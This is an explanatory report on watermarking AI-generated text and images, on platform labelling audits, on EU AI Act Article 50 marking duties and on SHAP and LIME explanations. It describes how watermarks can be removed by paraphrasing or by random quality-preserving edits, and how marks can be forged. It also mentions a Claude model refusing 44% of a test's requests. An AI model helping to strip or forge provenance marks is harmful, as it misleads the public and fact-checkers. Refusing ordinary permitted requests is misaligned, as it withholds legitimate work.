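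### A pattern in the choice of words

A provider can mark plain text by influencing the choice between words that would do equally well, since text has no pixels to adjust and loses its metadata when pasted into another document. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this that is now mainly of historical interest but is still the easiest to understand.

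A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before the model picks one. This multiplies the odds of picking a green token by *e*^δ. If green and red tokens start out equally likely, a δ of 2 raises the chance of a green one from 50% to 88%. If the only sensible next token is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the same δ leaves it above 99%, so predictable text carries hardly any watermark.

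A reader sees nothing unusual. But anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and compute

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* the number of green ones and *γ* the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

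In a text of 200 tokens with *γ* = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24, and an unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times. If somebody then rewrites parts of the text and the count falls to 112, *z* drops to 1.70, which about one unmarked text in 22 would reach by chance.

An examiner who wants to catch the rewritten text has to lower the threshold to 1.70, which leads to more false accusations against people who wrote their own texts. Among a million human-written texts, a threshold of 4.24 leads to about 11 false accusations and a threshold of 1.70 to about 45,000. Suppose the examiner also tests 10,000 watermarked texts that people have rewritten in the same way, so that their counts average 112. The lower threshold catches roughly half of these, or 5,000, so nine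 out of ten accusations are false.

Even the figure of 11 is slightly too low, because the formula treats the count as if it could take any value. An exact calculation gives about 13 per million. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the *z*-score produces more false positives than expected when the green list has a fixed size. *BiMark* (2025) notes that the rate of misses depends on how freely the model could choose its words.

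### From green lists to SynthID-Text

The green list makes some words more likely than the model would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average. The model draws several candidate words at their usual probabilities, and the key and the last few words determine which one it uses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, uses a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves seem just as random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

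A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. The watermark contains no information about the user, and a detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even though the ideas are someone else's. A human text that Claude only proofread may carry too little of it to detect. The watermark would also be difficult to detect in the lender's refusal letters, because they are short and full of fixed phrases.

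Checking also depends on the provider, because each provider has its own key. Anthropic currently offers its detector to selected groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A fact-checker who doesn't know which system wrote a text has to try one provider's detector after another. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, expects this to become easier once the signatories of the EU code link their detectors, which they must do by 2 February 2027.

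Without the key, it is hard to establish whether a model marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. The test asks the model to repeat a phrase and then choose one of four words, and checks whether its choices depend on the preceding text as they would with a watermark. Ten versions of the test found no such pattern. Desyatirikov then used an open model with a known watermark to show how the test can miss an active watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same context has already occurred, and the test misses the watermark if the software also counts the prompt as earlier text.

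A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices, and none in two other Claude models that were not listed as watermarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of about the same size. Stronger evidence came later, when Anthropic began to watermark the other two models and one of them developed the same pattern. A supervisor who has to verify that a provider marks its text probably needs access to the detector.

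### SynthID in use

Google marks all its AI-generated imagery with its SynthID watermark, which OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also use. The number of marked images and videos had passed 100 billion by May 2026, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026), and 180 billion by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That month Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to anyone who signs in.

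Google's SynthID portal returns "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". According to its help page, an AI-made file might get the second result because its generator does not use SynthID or because heavy editing has damaged the signal. Google also acknowledges that in very rare cases the portal detects a watermark in content that has none, and advises people to collect other evidence before they decide anything.

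Google has published no error rates for the portal. The nearest figures come from its own tests of SynthID-O, the variant for partner companies. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures trigger a false alarm, the detector found 99.72% of marked pictures across the worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. At that false alarm rate, a million unmarked pictures would trigger 1,000 false alarms. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

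### What platforms do with the marks

Few people upload a clip to a detector before they believe it, so most depend on the platform to read the mark and show a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they detect AI content from marks embedded when it was made. Three audits tested this detection by posting AI-generated files and counting the labels. Indicator ran the first in October 2025 and the second in March 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the third, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), on 21 September 2026, after the EU's marking duty had begun to apply to new generators.

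| Audit | Test posts | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 images and videos on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best performer |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% overall; 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

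Labelling has probably improved, but by less than the table suggests. Instagram labelled 14% of 105 images from three companies' tools in the earlier audit and 82% of 17 files from ten tools in the later one, which used a single new account on each platform. Neither audit is representative of everything that people upload.

Missing marks explain only a small part of the failures in September, because 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. OpenAI's files, for example, had both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled them, but TikTok and YouTube did not. Incompatible formats are one cause. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them with a metadata field from the news industry's photo standard, as the IPTC explains, but had not added Content Credentials.

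Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still identify their own companies' files. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the downloaded files. A clip moved from one platform to another is therefore likely to lose its manifest but may keep its watermark.

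The same researchers searched ordinary users' posts for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The median view count was 160,000 across these deepfakes and those found through AI-related search terms. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

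### Whether a watermark can resist removal

The theoretical limit comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as compression or copying and pasting. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker has two things:

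- a way to judge whether a new version is as good an answer to the prompt as the original
- a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated often enough, can reach the whole range of good answers.

The proof relies on watermarked answers being a small part of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and discards those that lower the quality, moves from one good answer to another and almost certainly ends on an unmarked one. The result need not mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or even know which watermark the provider uses.

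Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three text watermarks. It lowered the average *z*-score of the green-list method from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse. The researchers expect better models to give attackers an advantage, because such models also judge quality better.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, accept the logic but dispute that attackers have these tools. They generated 270 watermarked texts with three methods and attacked them with edits ranging from single words to whole documents. Even after as many as a thousand steps, other language models could identify which of two starting texts each result came from in all 4,555 tests. The edited texts were therefore still far too close to their starting points for the theorem to apply. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a standard accuracy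 measure against human opinion. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but this fell to about 10% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

This shows that the theorem's assumptions failed with the models of 2024 and early 2025. The theorem still holds whenever its assumptions do, and a better judge of quality would weaken one of the two obstacles. Harel-Canada and colleagues also note that the attack is only of interest when the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one, because somebody with an equally good unmarked model can generate a new text.

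A further theorem, in *CLUE-MARK* (2024), rules out a perfect watermark without assuming any such tools. A perfect watermark would have four properties: the detector never flags unmarked content, it always flags marked content, nobody without the key can tell the two apart, and the mark survives every change that preserves quality. If nobody can tell the two apart, swapping a marked picture for an equally good unmarked one counts as a change that preserves quality. The detector would then have to flag the unmarked picture, which the first property forbids. Designers must therefore give up at least one property, and in practice they give up perfect robustness.

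A drafter should therefore ask which changes a watermark has to survive, and how often. A duty can realistically require it to survive ordinary compression, cropping and resharing, but withstanding every attempt at removal may be impossible.

### False marks

An attacker can also add a mark where none belongs. A forged watermark could make a genuine recording of a politician look synthetic, or make a provider seem responsible for a picture that its system never made. Signed metadata is harder to forge because a forger would need the provider's private key, but anyone with their own valid certificate can still sign a false statement. Gowal and colleagues consider a perfectly secure watermark impossible and try to make attacks harder, for instance by limiting how many queries the detector accepts and by giving the encoder only to trusted customers. These precautions are hard to reconcile with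 public access to detectors, because an attacker can learn a little about how the detector works from every answer. Google sets daily limits on its portal and bans bulk checking by software.

Most misleading marks probably involve no attacker. For example, a largely genuine photograph may get an AI label because the photographer used an AI tool for a small repair. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against a wrong label. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that come from its own detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as embedded marks.

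### Open-weight models and missing marks

All these techniques depend on the provider controlling the software that produces the final file. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the user controls that software. SynthID's image encoder works on the finished picture, so a user who runs a generator at home can leave that step out. The text watermark is applied when the software picks the next word, so the user can remove that step too. Developers can train a watermark into the parameters themselves, but users can train the parameters further, which may weaken the mark. A marking duty on the developer of such a model therefore mainly covers the output of users who keep the default settings.

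Settings can also affect watermarking in hosted models. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

A check may find no mark because a person made the file, the generator adds no marks, the file predates marking, a platform stripped the metadata, editing damaged the watermark, or the checker used the wrong provider's detector. The result alone does not show which of these reasons applies.

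The absence of a mark can still be evidence that a clip is real. Suppose half of 100 alarming clips are synthetic, and a detector finds a mark on 60% of the synthetic ones and never gives a false alarm. It flags 30 clips. Of the 70 unflagged clips, 20 are synthetic, so the chance that an unflagged clip is fake is 29%, down from 50% before the test. But this calculation only works if the marks are missing by accident. If the makers of the synthetic clips all deliberately chose a generator that adds no mark, the detector flags none of the 100 clips, and the chance stays at 50%.

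Viewers may assume that content without an AI label is not AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelling some AI content increased people's belief in misleading AI content that had no label. A platform or detector that finds no mark should therefore show "no supported mark found" rather than "not AI".

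## Complying with the EU rules on marking and labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act makes marks and labels compulsory. It contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The interaction is obviously with an AI |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in |
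| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them | Deployer | None besides crime-fighting |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Lighter rules for art and satire; no label for text with human review or editorial control and an editorially responsible person |

Each transparency duty has an exception for lawful work against crime, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as AI.

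The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article and give examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out practical measures for marking and labelling.

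It is slightly unclear when the guidelines took effect. In July the Commission approved only their content. They were to apply only from their formal adoption, which would follow once all the translations were ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. When last updated, on 5 November, it offered them in every official EU language except Romanian. Formal adoption has probably taken place, but the page gives no date for it. A company gains little by waiting for certainty, because Article 50 itself has applied since 2 August.

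### Telling people that they face an AI

The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. Interaction means a two-way exchange, so the duty covers a chatbot on the lender's website but not a spam filter. The assistant that drafts refusal letters is a borderline case. If an employee properly reviews each letter and sends it, the applicant is dealing with the employee. But the European Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty. A supervisor could therefore argue that applicants are dealing directly with the assistant if employees only glance at its drafts before sending them.

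No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard from consumer law, that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. A provider whose users may include children or elderly people must consider what those users would notice.

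One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell people they are talking to an AI, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled or become attached, as with financial advice and AI companions. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever a user asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague. A watermark is not enough either, because people cannot see it.

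### Which content needs a mark

Any provider that offers a content-generating AI system in the EU must ensure that the system's output is marked, wherever the provider is based. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A developer that publishes a model without building a system around it has no duties under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to build in a watermark. A company that turns the model into an image generator and offers it under its own name must ensure that the images are marked.

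The exception for editing is wide. It covers grammar correction, blurred faces, colour adjustments and even AI translations, but summaries, replaced faces and cloned voices must be marked. The duty also excludes source code, single words, messages that pass only between machines, and strictly technical material that safeguards keep within a company. The lender's refusal letters do not qualify for that last exclusion because they go to applicants.

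The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The phrase resembles "to the extent possible" in the 2019 ethics guidelines, but the Commission has limited how far a provider can rely on it. Feasibility does not depend on a company's own resources, so a provider cannot argue that its engineers were unable to do what others do. However, it does not have to use a technique that is still experimental. The Act also lets it take cost into account, which leaves supervisors and courts a good deal to decide.

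### What providers promise under the Code

Providers that sign the Code agree to mark most content with both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chat message, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark because current techniques do not work reliably on text that short.

If the lender's assistant writes a 300-word refusal letter and delivers it as a PDF, the letter needs two layers of marking, metadata and a watermark. The same text in a chat window needs only the watermark, and a 30-word reply there needs no mark. Text copied out of the PDF loses the metadata but keeps the watermark, which is harder to detect. A system such as a car's navigation voice also needs only one layer if technical measures prevent its output from leaving the product.

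The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires marks to withstand, as far as feasible, changes such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Providers must also test against deliberate removal and forgery. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own, so one provider's detector may miss far more marked pictures than another's even though both providers claim to comply. A supervisor can ask for the documentation and access to the tools, and should probably run its own tests.

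Detection must normally be free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. The public must have access to the detector if they may see the content. For now, providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because misleading results are more likely. The user can download a signed result containing the time and a hash of the submitted file, and a newsroom could keep this result as evidence. The provider must delete the submitted file immediately after the check.

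By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can choose among several methods:

- a common way to send queries, so that one tool can consult many providers' detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of providers
- another solution that works comparably well.

Fact-checkers will benefit only where the company behind the content has signed. Metadata has had to follow open standards from the start.

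The Code does little about marks that disappear after upload. Signatories must try to preserve metadata in files that users upload to their AI systems, and must forbid users from removing it. Signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve it there, and a platform that only spreads other people's content is not a deployer under Article 50. A generator's provider can therefore meet every commitment on metadata and still have it disappear on the first upload, as it did in most of the September audit's downloads. The largest platforms have a separate duty to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes among its measures.

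### What the marks leave out about people

The required mark shows that AI made the content, but it need not name the provider. The Code only encourages signatories to record the system's name, the provider's name and the time of generation. A match in a provider's own detector usually identifies the provider anyway, but a shared detector might return only "AI-generated".

The person who typed the request is harder to trace. Logging outputs is optional under the Code, and a provider that logs them must limit how long it keeps them. The Code also states that nothing in this measure creates "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". According to the European Commission, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark that contains an account number is hard to reconcile with that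 position.

Privacy is a good reason for this choice, because a mark that led back to an account would expose an anonymous satirist or a journalist's source as easily as a hoaxer. But the choice also makes the hoaxer harder to hold responsible. An investigator would have to use other laws to obtain account records that the provider keeps for purposes such as billing or security.

### Labelling deepfakes

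Deployers must label deepfakes themselves and cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so an invented colonel announcing a coup in Paris counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

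The duty does not cover the French coup video because it does not apply to deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026. If the same teenager made the video today, his location in Burkina Faso would not exempt him, because the Commission treats posting on the open internet as foreseeing use in the EU. His motive is harder to assess. People who act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity are not deployers, and the guidelines expressly exempt individuals who share deepfakes on social media in that capacity. An activity is professional if it brings regular economic benefit, or if the person is otherwise engaged in a business, trade or freelance activity. Seven euros is unlikely to count as regular economic benefit, but a supervisor could argue that running an account to earn advertising money is a business even if it earns little.

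If the person who made the clip is exempt, nobody has to label it. Facebook only spreads the clip, and the company behind the generator has to mark its output but not label it. The labelling duty fits advertisers, broadcasters and political parties better than the private individuals who make many hoaxes. Among companies, responsibility depends on who controls the use of AI. An advertising agency that uses AI is the deployer, but a client that only orders the advertisement is not, and neither is the agency's individual designer.

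Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so where it does not spoil the work, for example in the credits or on a cinema ticket. The ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain, so a documentary with a synthetic speech by a real politician would normally need a clear label.

Signatories to the Code use a label built around the letters "AI", and the EU provides free icons with "generated" or "modified" beside the letters. In user tests across several member states, icons with one of these words did better than icons without. Video carries the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that someone who joins late or sees a short excerpt may notice it. Audio begins with a spoken notice.

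### AI-written text and the editor's exception

The duty to label text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It covers a newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision and a listed company's AI-written report to investors, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

AI-generated text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption does not cover deepfakes, so a newspaper still has to label a synthetic video that it has checked thoroughly.

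The Commission interprets the first condition as requiring reviewers to have relevant knowledge and to examine what the text claims, at a minimum by checking facts. A spelling check is not enough, nor is approval by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The second condition requires somebody to bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of that person or function.

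Under the Code, media companies already subject to editorial standards and press regulation may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the responsible person's name, role and contact details and describes the staff and measures involved in the review. They must also publish contact details, but they do not have to document individual reviews.

### Whether the exception produces real review

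There are sensible reasons for this exception. A newspaper is responsible for a false accusation in its pages whether a reporter or a language model wrote it, so anyone harmed can already pursue the newspaper. A label would add little, because, as Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge, labels show where content came from, not whether it can be trusted. Detailed records of each review could also reveal confidential sources or let a government inspect editorial decisions, and the Code expressly protects both sources and editorial independence. The exception also encourages checking, since publishers would have less reason to pay editors if they had to label every AI-assisted article, however carefully it had been edited.

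The objection is that a publisher can also use the exception by merely claiming to have checked the text. If a publisher expects an AI label to put readers off, naming an editor is an easy way to avoid the label. The name identifies who is responsible for the article, but it is no evidence that the editor read it. The same problem arose with the lender's reviewer and her 400 refusals a day, but the lender's log at least showed how long she spent on each file, which the Code does not require news websites to record.

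Suppose such a website publishes 120 AI-written, 600-word articles a day, and its only editor works eight hours without a break. She has four minutes for each article. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes almost two and a half minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half to check the facts. The website may still fail the Commission's test on nearly every article, even if it has a named editor, a published address and a written policy.

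A supervisor could discover this without a log of each review, by comparing the number of published articles with the staff assigned to the work, whom the policy has to describe. Watermarks could also help, because the provider has to mark the text even where the publisher doesn't have to label it. A researcher with access to a text detector could run it on the website's unlabelled articles and complain to the authority about those that carry a mark. A mark would only be a reason to ask about the review, since an editor may have checked every fact and found nothing to change. A publisher that wanted to avoid such questions could have another system paraphrase the text to remove the mark.

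The exception ensures that someone is responsible for the publication. That may be enough for established newspapers, since courts and press councils can already examine how they work. But the exception encourages other publishers to review text in name only unless supervisors insist on evidence. A careful publisher would keep a short record of the review, which the Code allows but does not require. The record would include the reviewer, the time, the main corrections and a hash of the approved text to reveal later changes. It need not include a journalist's sources.

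### Agents that act for someone

The other rule that involves a responsible person applies to AI agents. In the European Commission's interpretation, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the lender's agent phones an employer to confirm an applicant's salary, it must say that it is an AI calling on the lender's behalf. If it sends the question to another company's agent and no person is meant to see the exchange, the duty does not apply.

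This requirement goes further than the wording of Article 50 of the Act, which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission adds that they must also learn which person or company the agent acts for (its principal), because whoever delegated authority to the agent should be accountable for the consequences. This fits the purpose of the law, since an employer who learns only that the caller is a machine does not know whom to complain to. But a provider could contest this reading in court, and the outcome is uncertain.

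The duty also rests on the provider. The provider does not know in advance whom each copy of the agent will serve, so it has to design the agent to obtain the principal's identity and pass it on. If the provider cannot predict whether the agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

A user can still give the agent a false name, which the agent then repeats as true. The Commission therefore suggests verifiable credentials where feasible, for instance through the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and powers. Without such proof, the employer has only the agent's claim that it is calling for the lender. Even if the name is verified, contract law determines whether the lender is bound by what the agent agreed to.

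Agents must also identify themselves to the people they work for at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or rely on another AI system's output. The lender's employee should therefore learn that a salary confirmation came from another AI system, which is a good reason to check it before refusing the loan.

### No duty to give a reason

A company can comply with all of Article 50 without explaining any output, so any right to an explanation must come from elsewhere in EU law. If the lender's chatbot tells an applicant that the loan is refused, it must identify itself as AI, but Article 50 does not require it to say which facts counted against the applicant. Nor does the article require a deployer of emotion recognition to say why it uses the system, though data protection law may. The reasoning text an agent writes before its answer needs no mark, because the Commission treats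 it as an intermediate step.

### Signatories, fines and enforcement

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, with some organisations signing both. The signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Midjourney or xAI. The signatories to the deployer section include advertising agencies, several Lithuanian and Greek news outlets and the National Bank of Romania.

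Meta signed the code, although it had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models, claiming that the earlier code restricted innovation (Euronews, 2025). Its European policy chief, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents the new commitment as continuing work that Meta began in 2024. Companies that have not signed may still mark AI outputs. Apple has not signed, but *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists it among the companies Google works with on AI transparency.

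The European Commission says that a senior executive with power to bind the organisation must sign the Code. If a company signs, supervisors concentrate on whether it keeps its commitments under the Code, and may count those commitments in its favour when they set a fine. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods meet the law. The Commission expects the company to compare those methods with the Code measure by measure, and warns that the company may face more requests for information.

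Breaching any Article 50 duty, including the duty to mark outputs, carries a maximum fine of 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the higher to larger ones. If the website with one editor has a turnover of 400,000 euros a year, it risks a fine of at most 12,000 euros. That may be less than the cost of employing enough editors to review its articles properly, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a small publisher.

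National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, including the providers of many of the best-known chatbots. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a loan applicant who discovers that the lender's adviser was an undisclosed chatbot does not have to prove any loss. The grace period for older generators has ended, so an authority can test their new outputs, but it cannot demand marks on files they produced before 2 August.

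## Explaining a score or classification after the fact

A log can show which version of a model refused a loan, but not which facts in the file affected the score. If the model is as simple as a points table, anybody can work that out by hand. A model made of hundreds of decision trees is too complicated for that, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation. This is usually a feature attribution, which assigns each input (feature) a number for its share in the output. An attribution is faithful if it identifies what caused the output. Faithfulness is hard to judge because a feature's share depends on what the case is compared with.

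### One refusal, three correct answers

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant 10 penalty points, or 50 if the applicant has both a late payment and a short credit history. The lender refuses anyone with 30 or more. An applicant with both gets 50 points and is refused. How many of those points are due to the late payment?

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a late payment alone harm somebody with a clean file? | 10 points without it, 10 with it | 0 |
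| Would this applicant have fewer points without the late payment? | 50 points with it, 10 without it | 40 |
| What is the late payment's share of the 40 points between this applicant and a clean file? | The average of 0 and 40 | 20 |

All three answers (40, 0 and 20 points) are correct. An applicant who thinks the late payment is an error needs to know about the 40 points, because the loan would be approved without them. The 0 can reassure someone with a long credit history who has just missed a payment. The 20 is a fair way to divide 40 points between two factors that jointly produced them, but no change to the file would improve the score by exactly 20 points.

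### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

The 20 is a Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's fair share of what a team wins together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. They called the resulting attributions SHAP values. For feature *i* the value is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

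where *n* is the number of features and the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change that feature *i* makes when it joins *S*, and the left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the late payment comes either before the short history and adds 0, or after it and adds 40. Each order has a weight of one half, which gives 20. The short history also gets 20.

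Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine three properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. An absent feature gets a value of zero. A feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP, but the values are unique only once somebody has chosen the baseline.

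The points assigned to each factor depend on the baseline, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The example used a clean file as the baseline. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with all past applicants, half of whom have a short history and a tenth of whom have a late payment, independently of each other. The late payment gets 27 points and the short history 11. If the lender compares the applicant only with people who also have a short history but paid on time, the late payment gets all 40 points and the short history none.

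This matters in the United States, where a lender must give a refused applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the official interpretation of the rule gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed and the other with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore each follow a different official example and give the same person different reasons.

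Shanklin and colleagues also examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features, compares the applicant with an approved profile, and names the groups with the largest Shapley values. With the penalty points, the two factors tie at 20, so a notice with room for one reason would have to leave out an equally important one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that in such procedures, even values that add up exactly do not show that the lender chose an appropriate reference applicant. It also warns that a large value for a group such as revolving credit does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

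The formula also takes a lot of computation. With 20 features there are 524,288 sets *S* for each feature, so the software usually samples some of them, and two runs can give slightly different values. To reduce the computation, it often treats features as independent. The explanation may then rely on scores for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced an older method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a simple model around a single case:

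1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance 5,000, by switching off some of its features at random.
2. It runs the copies through the original model and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original case.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients in the formula are the explanation.

There are only four possible files for the refused applicant. LIME gives the late payment 40 points if it leaves out the clean file because it is furthest from the applicant's, and 20 if it weights all four files equally. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting, so whoever runs LIME can influence the answer. The narrow fit, which leaves out the clean file, predicts −30 points for that file, while the model gives it 10. This error is acceptable for LIME, because the formula only has to be accurate near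 the case, but it would mislead somebody who used the explanation for a different applicant.

LIME can still be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Developers could not have detected this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

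The method can only explain a result in terms of the features it varies. For pictures, it switches patches on and off, so it cannot explain a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of a sepia tint over the whole image. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that represents it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and reporting this with the explanation.

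### Saliency maps and whether they depend on the model

For pictures, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. People tend to judge such a map by whether it highlights the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to show that this can be badly misleading.

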